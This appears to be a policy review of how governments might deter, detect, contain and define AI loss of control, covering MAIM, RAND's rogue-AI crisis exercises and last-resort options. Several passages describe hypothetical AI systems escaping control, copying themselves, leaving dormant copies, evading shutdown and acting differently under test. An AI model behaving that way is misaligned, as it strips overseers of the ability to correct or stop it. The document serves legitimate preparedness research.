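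*Superintelligence Strategy* also has an internal conflict. It combines MAIM with a non-proliferation policy that requires companies to guard their model weights against terrorists and hostile states, but much of that security would also keep out the saboteurs on whom MAIM relies. Meanwhile, RAND and IST were trying to show how AI companies could withstand the most capable state hackers, and Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, urged governments to disperse data centres because they were becoming military targets. Following this advice would reduce the vulnerability on which MAIM depends.

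RAND's most serious objection was that MAIM would lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both sides threaten to start a war over ambiguous signs. Mazarr argued that MAIM reverses the Cold War logic of MAD, under which neither side could profit from striking first, because both sides are now supposed to be ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, and compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

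That comparison supports RAND's argument more than theirs. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, nor did Iraq when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. In the 1960s both superpowers considered attacking China's nuclear programme but held back. Mowshowitz pointed to North Korea, which built its bomb after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it. These cases suggest that governments sometimes attack a weak country's programme, but they give little reason to expect governments to bomb data centres in a country with hundreds of nuclear warheads.

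Finally, RAND questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A government that stops its AI project to avoid sabotage loses the same thing it would lose if the sabotage succeeded, so it may as well continue in case the sabotage fails. Nuclear retaliation deters because it would destroy cities, which a government can keep by not attacking. The threat of sabotage also gives a government a reason to speed up, because a country that reaches superintelligence before the attack may be able to prevent it.

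This objection is slightly overstated, because few governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project they were sure a rival would wreck. Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, which would have to divert money to defences and might choose less provocative methods. That is a reasonable case for sabotage as a way to hinder a rival, but the words "mutual assured" imply a stronger effect.

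In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford asked whether Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were predicting MAIM or recommending it. If they were predicting it, showing that MAIM is dangerous doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to have meant it partly as a prediction and partly as a recommendation. They thought that states would want to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommended, and that agreed steps and inspections would make this less dangerous.

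But the prediction also holds only if governments believe in superintelligence strongly enough to risk war over it, and know that their rivals do too. In 2026 Mazarr saw no sign that either government thought this way. Most reports he knew of found that Chinese experts expected a gradual competition, in which spreading the technology mattered as much as having the best model.

Some alignment researchers shared RAND's doubts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has warned about uncontrolled superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* credits Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang with recognising that states won't remain passive, but criticises their plan on much the same grounds as RAND did. It even draws on Mazarr's earlier work on the conditions for successful deterrence.

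### Whether AGI would end the nuclear stalemate

MAIM assumes that a rival's superintelligence would threaten national survival. In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published a collection of five papers on the AGI race by Kreps and colleagues. In one of them, the political scientist James Fearon disputed this assumption, arguing that AGI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear power. The attacker would have to get an immensely complicated operation right the first time, without a realistic test, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon worried more about AGI helping small groups build weapons of mass destruction and turn societies against themselves.

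If Fearon is right, the case for sabotage is much weaker. In the first row of the table, halving the loss from 100 to 50 reduces the expected benefit to 15, which is less than the cost of 17. His argument is strongest on testing, because no planner, however intelligent, can rehearse a disarming strike against a real enemy. It is weaker if superintelligence produces several generations of new weapons before the defender can adapt. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows for roughly this when it describes a possible "wonder weapon" that overwhelms any enemy system. Mitre had put the same possibility first among his five problems.

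Leaders might still act on a mistaken belief about a rival's weapons, as Mitre had warned the Senate. Karl Mueller, who had helped write RAND's reply to MAIM, shared this worry in his paper for the collection. He sorted the ways to prevent an attack on an AGI project into three groups. A government can make the attack unlikely to succeed, for example by hiding or hardening its facilities. It can also threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive, for instance by sharing technology. Retaliation is the hardest to arrange, because a country can't credibly threaten to punish a cyberattack or an assassination if it may never find out who was responsible.

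Two other contributors disagreed about the speed of the race. Sarah Kreps argued that the most dangerous time is before AGI, when nobody knows what anyone else has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought speed itself was the danger, because competition leads companies to neglect safety and security. He expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

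Kreps is right that uncertainty leads to miscalculation, but the "open" and "faster" parts of her proposal are hard to combine, because a company or government that believes it is racing has a strong reason to keep its results secret.

In the fifth paper, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe placed AI in a "dead zone" for traditional arms control. Inspectors can tell a missile factory from a car factory, but military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors checking a treaty would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe proposed an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. This could help a government decide whether an approaching drone belongs to an army. It would do less to prevent loss of control, since a misaligned system could just as easily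 come from a civilian laboratory.

### Riding out the race

In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack is to absorb it before retaliating. David Frelinger and Mueller borrowed the term for *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which RAND published in April 2026. They wanted the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that an enemy would gain little by attacking it, and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The strategy is meant to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

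Of the plans considered here, this is the closest to Wohlstetter's, because it lowers the value of a first strike instead of threatening one. It also depends less on intelligence agencies, since a government can keep spare data centres and protect its power supply without knowing how far its rival has got.

Mazarr reached a similar position through different reasoning. He expected superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. Under his proposed "Resilient Equilibrium," the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would also gather better intelligence on AI, keep up in AI development and, above all, make society as a whole harder to disrupt. He admitted that promises alone would not achieve much because the two governments trust each other so little.

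The plan depends on Mazarr's forecast of gradual progress. If AI research speeds up sharply once machines do most of it, a country could fall far behind before its rival's promise of restraint meant much. He would reply that even rapid research progress takes years to turn into tested weapons and manufactured goods. That is probably true of missiles and submarines, but less so of cyberweapons, which are software.

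In July 2026, RAND went further and presented resilience as a competitive advantage. A country that isn't first to develop advanced AI might still pull ahead later if it recovers better from the accidents and disruption that follow. But resilience does not slow the race, so it does not address Brundage's concern that developers under pressure will skip the work of keeping their systems under control.

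### Loss of control between states

A month later, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes treated loss of control as one of five ways AGI might change the balance of power between the United States and China. He assumed that AGI was imminent or already existed, without trying to predict whether it would arrive. The five mechanisms were economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and political effects that follow from the other four. He then considered the choices facing both governments in four phases, from when both are pursuing AGI to when both have it.

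Stokes doubted that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate the other. That country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost, and it might fail. He also found that AGI was becoming a higher priority in Beijing but was not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. Both points count against the assumptions behind MAIM.

Listing misalignment beside economic growth and new weapons is useful because it makes analysts of US–China relations consider it, even those who might skip a report on AI safety. But a mechanism that shifts power usually has a winner. If an AI system disabled China's ports for a month, the United States might gain, at least for a while. If the system spread through networks everywhere, both countries would lose, and a framework for judging the balance of power between them would be of little use.

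CNAS advised the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China developed it first. It also recommended tracking the performance of the most advanced AI systems and talking to China about AGI. None of its nine recommendations is mainly about keeping an American AGI under control. Stealing a Chinese system could itself create a control problem, because the system might have a fault that its developers had missed.

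Loss of control can also start a conflict by mistake. If a runaway AI system causes a country's power stations to fail, the government may blame a foreign enemy. This danger came up in an exercise on rogue AI that RAND ran for officials. Under MAIM, a country that has lost control of a system also has a strong reason to hide it, since admitting it might bring an attack. It would then be keeping the emergency secret when other countries could help by disconnecting networks or sharing what they know. Danzig had recommended the opposite in 2018, urging the United States to agree with its opponents on reporting systems and contingency plans.

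CNAS reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI at their meeting in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, wrote a few weeks later that there was little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. The two accounts are compatible, because a channel commits neither government to anything. But the governments would need one first if either had to explain that an attack was coming from its AI systems and not from its military.

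### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Nuclear strategy covers many of alignment researchers' concerns, including that competition will leave too little time for safety and that leaders will act on poor information. It also gives officials familiar jobs, such as inspecting sites, setting up hotlines and planning for crises.

The nuclear analogy is weakest where the AI itself becomes the danger. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points out that a nuclear missile does nothing until people launch it, while a superintelligence would act on its own. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would be powerful enough to defeat a rival superpower's armed forces. That same power would threaten the country that built it if that country lost control.

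The risk of losing control of AI changes even the simplest model of the race. RAND has compared the race to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle its researchers developed in the 1950s. In it, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. The comparison works if the prize for racing alone is large. If both governments thought that whoever finished first would probably lose control, racing alone would no longer be attractive, and each could hold back for its own sake. Whether the two countries are trapped in a race therefore depends heavily on how likely people think loss of control is. A government that considers the risk minor will see a prisoner's dilemma, even if a more worried one sees a shared interest in waiting.

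MAIM also aims its threat at the wrong party, the government that owns a project rather than a misaligned system that has escaped that government's control. Bombing a data centre might still shut the system down, but only if it has not already copied itself elsewhere.

Wohlstetter wanted weapons that could survive an attack, because their survival kept the peace. With a rogue AI, people need the opposite, a system they can reliably find and shut down. Spare data centres, backup power and dispersed copies of a model would protect American AI from a Chinese strike, but they would also give a misaligned system more places to keep running. Mazarr did include AI alignment and control in his plans for resilience, and a careful design could protect AI from attack without making it harder to shut down, for instance by giving each site its own means of shutdown that does not depend on the network.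 Somebody would have to build this in from the start and decide who has the authority to use it.

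## 2025–2026: Crisis exercises and plans for an AI that escapes control

Starting in the spring of 2025, RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times in two months, with 50 people in all playing the officials who would have to stop a runaway AI. The players doubted that the government could shut down the machines under attack, and said the country had no plan for doing so. Over the next year or so, RAND and CNAS published several proposals to address these problems.

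### The Day After exercises

Robot Insurgency is part of RAND's Day After AGI series, which adapts a crisis exercise format that RAND researchers had developed years earlier. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss courses of action from their fictional staff and agree on advice for the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. In some runs, the players end by working out what the government could have done beforehand.

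The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Players don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. By October 2025 it had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven. In one of them, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have already built it.

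In RAND's report on Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues expected the government's AGI policy to develop through crises more than through advance planning. So during each run of the exercise, notetakers recorded the information players needed and the capabilities and plans they wished they had. RAND treated the results as a list of things the government might prepare.

### The attack on Los Angeles

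The scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts services across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players must decide whether to act against a suspected government and whether to shut down digital systems.

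A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
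| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The players' advice depended on who or what they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to keep Beijing from moving next in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so if it guessed wrong in the first few days, it might lose the partner it needed most.

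Players in every run therefore wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They wanted the government to set up a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI before any crisis.

### What the players could not do

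In every run, the players wanted to switch off infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but thought the government had little ability to do either. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies build and run most of the machines, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. A compromised machine might also ignore a shutdown command, so some players suggested physical switches. Others worried about security and civil rights if manufacturers put such switches, which could also be useful to hackers, in a great many products.

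The players had no estimates of how much shutting down power or water would hurt the people who depend on it. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials needed to coordinate a response.

The players also wanted to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics, but they had no rules of engagement for this kind of enemy. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for recovery.

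In each run, at least some players wanted to keep AI research going during the attack because they expected to need AI for defence. That would be hard to do while isolating data centres, and a government would have to decide in advance which data centres to trust.

### How much four runs can prove

Only 17 of the 50 players had government experience, and 11 of those 17 played in the same run. Any finding that appeared "in all exercises" also appeared in the third run, where nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Such findings are some evidence that the problems are obvious to anyone who faces the scenario, but weak evidence about what a real cabinet would do.

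RAND designed the exercise to find out what players lacked, so it was almost certain to produce a list of missing capabilities. The list also does not show which capabilities would help most. RAND planned further runs in which players might have better-protected infrastructure or a way to trace the attack quickly. Comparing those runs with the originals would be a more useful test.

The finding that no plan existed was the players' opinion, which RAND did not check against the government's files. An agency might have a classified plan that the players had never heard of. Even so, a plan that former deputy secretaries and serving officials don't know about may not be much use in the first hours of an emergency.

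The designers decided that the AI would escape, so the exercise cannot show how likely an escape is. They also told the players after a week exactly what had attacked them. In a real crisis, that certainty might come much later or never, and the hardest decisions would be the ones players faced in the first turn, before they were told.

### The case for planning early

Chorev and Predd (July 2025) argued in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that events often set a president's agenda. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Chorev and Predd thought officials could have foreseen many of the forces behind such events but had mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take. They expected that AI could upend leaders'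 plans in the same way this decade, perhaps even during the current presidential term.

These examples show that governments are often unprepared, but not that a plan would have helped. The argument is more convincing for measures that would be useful in many emergencies, such as secure communications or a list of whom to call at each AI company. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting about such "no-regrets" steps with members of Congress Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. The agenda included loss of control, misuse and proliferation.

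### Detecting an escape and deciding that it is an emergency

RAND's European branch published a more specific plan the same month. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) covers cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It divides the government's task into detection, escalation and containment.

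Detection depends mostly on AI companies testing and monitoring their own models, with few independent checks. A model may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, and once a company releases a model's weights, other people can modify copies without anyone watching. Somani and colleagues wanted governments to agree with developers on what counts as loss of control and which signs to look for, and to keep track of large computing resources. In February 2026, IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) addressed the same problem using the intelligence agencies' practice of "indications and warning", which means watching for signs that an attack is coming.

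Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response. They recommended that AI companies write and rehearse their own procedures for escalating warnings to someone who can act on them, and that governments protect employees who speak out and consider making incident reports mandatory.

RAND's exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France illustrate why a threshold matters. Groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, to carry out cyberattacks. Shamir and colleagues reported that the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. The officials also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's dangers. Acting against the company meant admitting that their government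 had supported a harmful product.

People controlled FlowGPT throughout. A real loss of control could be harder to report, because the company might not notice it at first and might then have strong commercial reasons to hope it could fix the problem quietly. Mandatory reporting reduces that temptation, but it can't help with an escape the company hasn't detected.

Somani and colleagues considered firewalls and malware detection essential for containing an AI, but possibly insufficient. They warned that containment might fail if the AI had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed, so they wanted developers to have fast, flexible measures ready and to research them further.

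### Options of last resort

Michael Vermeer, who had led RAND's extinction study and helped write the report on Robot Insurgency, examined the options that would remain if containment failed in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumed that an AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent threat to humanity and to the survival of the US government. He looked for actions with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice.

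One option was to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would strongly affect only a fairly small area, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them, by Vermeer's rough calculation. The attack might harm people more than the AI, because power grids are vulnerable, while buildings weaken the pulse and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

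Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but nobody has a way to do it. The network has so many alternative routes that a capable AI could probably find a way around most interruptions. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt it down without the internet.

Vermeer thought using other AI programs was relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. Some could spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed, and others could search for the rogue AI and delete it. A program built to hunt the rogue AI might be too weak if its makers kept it under tight control, but could become another rogue AI if they didn't. It would have an advantage in computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it could.

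Vermeer found none of these options reliable and doubted that even a combination would be enough. He concluded that governments should coordinate their plans before a crisis and that prevention was most important.

His finding applies to the hardest case, in which an AI has already spread across the world and there is no time and no allies to help. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which might be enough to stop a system that is still inside its developer's building. The chances of success probably fall quickly as an AI spreads, which makes early detection more valuable than any weapon of last resort.

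The finding is also relevant to Vermeer's earlier argument against shutting down AI development as a precaution. If people have no dependable way to stop an AI after it escapes, they have more reason to delay AI development until they can prevent an escape. He listed a shutdown among the preventive measures that others had proposed, but did not judge between them. The case for delay still depends on how likely an escape is.

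Gruetzemacher (2026), who had reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND, found very little research on what to do once an AI is operating outside human control. He proposed a framework for containing and neutralising such a system and for preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand it. By September 2026 AI companies were building their own emergency shutdown tools, but *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reported that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

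### Who has the legal power to act

In November 2025, CNAS focused on the authority officials need to carry out an emergency plan. Egan and colleagues, funded by Founders Pledge, asked how the federal government could learn about dangerous AI, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. They included loss of control among the risks.

They wanted a standing working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. Their model was the Cyber Response Group, which has brought officials together regularly since 2016 and can set up a special team for a serious incident, as it did after the SolarWinds breach of 2020. The new group would write "playbooks" listing the powers available for each kind of AI risk and the people to inform. CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, would lead the technical work with funding of $59.2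 million, about 0.05% of American private investment in AI in 2024.

The main argument for preparing these decisions in advance is that AI can advance faster than the government can write rules. A federal regulation typically takes two or three years. In the 180 days between Trump's AI order of January 2025 and his AI Action Plan, the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. But plans also go out of date. The federal plan for cyber incidents, published in 2016, went eight years without a substantial revision.

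Egan and colleagues preferred to rely on voluntary reporting by AI companies at first, but wanted a plan ready to make information sharing and safety tests compulsory if that proved inadequate. One possible source of authority is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. Biden had used it for the reporting rules in his AI order, and critics objected that this stretched a defence law into peacetime regulation. The law's authorisation also lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by November.

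This approach avoids burdening companies before there is evidence of a problem, but if companies stop telling the government about dangerous behaviour, officials may not find out that voluntary reporting has failed. Egan and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking Congress to protect whistleblowers, who might reveal what their employers had withheld.

### Living with accidents

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) assumed that some AI accidents are unavoidable. He relied on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex, tightly connected systems, small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, however good the safety devices are. AI agents add speed and unpredictability to such systems. Jackson also cited a survey of companies using AI in which only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

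Jackson was interested in the futures between extinction and abundance, the two outcomes that much writing on AI considers. In those futures, a country's success depends on the net benefit of AI, meaning its benefit minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. In an invented example of how a slower country could catch up, AI brings each of two countries 100 units of benefit a year, and country A starts two years before country B. Accidents reduce A's benefit by 40 units a year and B's by only 20, so A gains 60 a year and B gains 80. Eight years after A started, both have gained 480, and from then on B is ahead.

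This gives governments and companies a selfish reason to prepare, and they can do much of the work without a forecast about AGI. Individuals, companies, utilities and local governments can contribute, as they did to civil defence during the Cold War. The backup systems that the Robot Insurgency players asked for would fit well into such a programme.

However, the argument works best for accidents that end. Engineers can repair a failed power grid, and the cost then goes into that year's total. An AI that keeps spreading and resists removal would keep causing damage until someone stopped it, and a permanent loss of control could not be entered in a yearly total and subtracted from the benefits.

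### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who would act | When | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chorev and Predd | National security leaders | Before any crisis | Existing powers are enough for planning |
| Somani and colleagues | AI companies, governments and their AI safety institutes | When agreed warning signs appear, though nobody has agreed on them yet | Company procedures, possibly new laws on reporting |
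| Vermeer | The US government alone | When a rogue AI that has spread worldwide threatens humanity and the government | The president for nuclear weapons, but shutting down the internet requires control of foreign networks |
| Egan and colleagues | A White House working group, with CAISI | When voluntary reporting fails or AI gains dangerous abilities | Existing laws such as the Defense Production Act, or new ones |
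| Jackson | Everyone from individuals to the national government | Now, and continuously | Mostly what owners and local governments already have |

The proposals are largely compatible because they address different stages of the same emergency. Those from RAND Europe and CNAS would help a government detect the emergency early. Jackson's measures would limit the damage if detection came late, and Vermeer's options are for use when early detection and efforts to limit the damage have both failed.

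The hardest decision comes between those stages, when the evidence is unclear and the system is still in only a few places. Cutting the power to a company's data centres would be most likely to work then, but it could be very expensive and might be a mistake. An official would find it easier to give that order on incomplete evidence if a threshold had been agreed in advance, because they could point to the rule.

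### What experts thought was feasible

RAND also studied whether legal and policy measures could make AI catastrophes less likely. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) used the Delphi method, which RAND invented early in the Cold War. Experts in a Delphi study answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their views after learning what the others think. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy judged 11 categories of measures over three rounds.

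The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures, and by the end they were more sceptical that most were feasible. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggested concentrating on steps that do not need federal action, and on modest improvements such as legal protection for researchers who test AI models for dangers.

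The panel had only two dozen people, and they answered in the weeks when Trump was revoking Biden's AI order, which may have made federal action look especially unlikely. A low rating could also mean either that a measure would not work or that it would not pass. The difference matters for an emergency plan because a serious incident can change what is politically possible within days. The officials in RAND's European exercises saw their imaginary crisis as a chance to win money and support for lasting reforms. A measure that has no chance in an ordinary year may therefore still be worth drafting, and CNAS's proposal for compulsory testing is one example.

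### What governments have adopted

California went furthest in making parts of these proposals law. Its Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state's emergency services and protect whistleblowers. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the law refers to loss of control. The requirements closely match those RAND Europe had recommended two months earlier, but legislators were already working on the bill by then, so RAND Europe's report is unlikely to have prompted them. The law fits the Delphi study's suggestion that progress might come from the states.

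The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers loss of control, and asks companies for safety evaluations and documentation. Most major American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only one chapter. In December 2025, Negele, Juijn and colleagues argued in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* that Europe still needed a preparedness plan for AGI itself.

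The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed agencies to collect and share intelligence on advanced AI projects abroad. Egan and colleagues welcomed this but found no mechanism in the plan for changing policy quickly when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. A bipartisan bill to protect AI whistleblowers, introduced in May 2025, was still in committee in November. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced another bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which mentions loss of control.

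Most of these measures are about information. California's law should help officials learn of an escape sooner, but it does not give them the option of a targeted shutdown, which players wanted in every run of RAND's exercise.

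## 2025–2026: What different researchers mean by "loss of control"

The European Union's code of practice and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill define loss of control differently. The EU code refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Senate bill lists several triggers, including an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that could cover a customer-service chatbot that answers in the wrong language. RAND Europe urged governments in July 2025 to settle on a shared definition, but over the next year researchers mostly added new ones.

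### The definitions side by side

"Loss of control" already had other meanings in defence. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It deals with who decides to attack and does not address machines that resist correction. In Apollo Research's loss-of-control playbook, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found American defence documents that use "loss of control" for an enemy taking over a weapon, for stolen information and for mishaps in air combat. Danzig used the phrase in 2018 for accidents with complex technology.

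Two international documents come closer to what alignment researchers mean by "loss of control." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for AI systems that nobody controls and that people could bring back under control only at extreme cost, if at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it similarly but also includes people passively giving up control. At IST, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead began with a single operator who can no longer contain or undo what a system does.

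| Source | Core phrase | Must the loss last? | Does gradual surrender count? | Whose control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "human judgment over the use of force" | No | Not addressed | Commanders and operators |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "behaves contrary to its instruction" | No | Not addressed | Designers and operators |
| EU code | "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" | No | Unclear | People in general |
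| Somani and colleagues (RAND Europe) | "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" | No | Unclear | Not specified |
| Stix and colleagues (Apollo) | Three degrees of severity and persistence | Only in the highest degree | Left out | Society's |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "outside of anyone's control" | Yes, or be extremely costly to reverse | Treated separately | Everyone's |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (IST) | "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" | The operator cannot reverse the harm | Discussed, but outside the definition | The operator's |
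| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | "no clear path to regaining control" | Yes, as far as anyone can see | Yes | Everyone's |

Under the international report's definition, control is lost only when an AI system is outside anyone's control, so the theft of a model that then obeys the thief does not count. A Pentagon official used to the older meaning might well call that a loss of control.

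### Goals and malfunctions

None of these definitions strictly requires an AI system to have goals of its own. The international report concentrates on systems that undermine oversight, but notes that a person might instruct one to do so. Stix and colleagues listed "pure malfunctions", or faults with no misaligned goal behind them, as a possible cause alongside misalignment. They doubted that solving alignment would prevent all of these malfunctions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) takes a safety-engineering approach, in which people have lost control whenever a system leaves the limits that keep it safe. This can happen even if every part works as designed.

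How to respond to a loss of control depends on its cause. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates adversarial cases, in which an AI deliberately works against human control, from accidental ones, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to intervene. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, because the danger ends once the connection is cut. An adversarial AI could leave dormant copies on other devices and wait for people to restore the network, so he recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic measures, none of which should be lifted until the threat is removed.

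Responders may not know in the first hours whether they face a hostile system or a software fault. Treating every incident as adversarial would be safer if the system were hostile, but it could mean shutting down a network because of a fault.

### Permanent losses and gradual ones

The 2025 edition of the international report counted a situation as loss of control only if there was "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether situations where recovery was possible but extremely costly would count, and the 2026 edition made clear that they do. Gruetzemacher built on the new wording, arguing that governments need a plan for responding to those situations but have to prevent ones where recovery is impossible, for instance by giving power stations physical shutdown controls that no software can override.

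People can usually tell whether a loss of control is permanent only after they have tried to reverse it. A definition based on permanence is suitable for deciding which risks deserve the most prevention, but it works poorly for deciding when to raise an alarm, because officials would have to wait for their countermeasures to fail.

Gradual surrender is a different problem because it doesn't require an AI to resist human control. The international report covers it mainly under human autonomy, where it cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. If such losses grew, people might keep the legal power to switch the AI off but be unable to manage without it.

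IST illustrated the difference with the Soviet Union. Citizens lost control *to* a political system as they ceded property and free speech to the party. They also lost control *of* the system, which came to exist mainly to preserve itself. The distinction is helpful, but IST's formal definition covers only the second kind. It requires an AI system to break authorised limits, which doesn't happen when a society willingly hands over its decisions.

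In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili described loss of control as a gradual erosion of oversight "that's already happening", although the report itself calls loss of control hypothetical.

### Who loses control, and of what

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writers define loss of control without first defining control. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so one always has to ask who has control and at what level. For example, a company might lose control of its delivery schedule without humanity losing control of anything.

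Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people can also lose control without an AI gaining it. If a faulty AI system wrecks a payment network, for example, people can no longer pay for things, but the AI doesn't control payments either. Such losses don't require superintelligence, and Chin and colleagues accept that they have long existed. Their definition is therefore a good checklist for finding weaknesses but too broad for a law on AI emergencies, since a storm that closes a port would also qualify as a loss of control.

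### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to work out what researchers mean from the disasters they describe. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four leading definitions. Only 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They plotted these 12 by severity, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They then proposed three categories:

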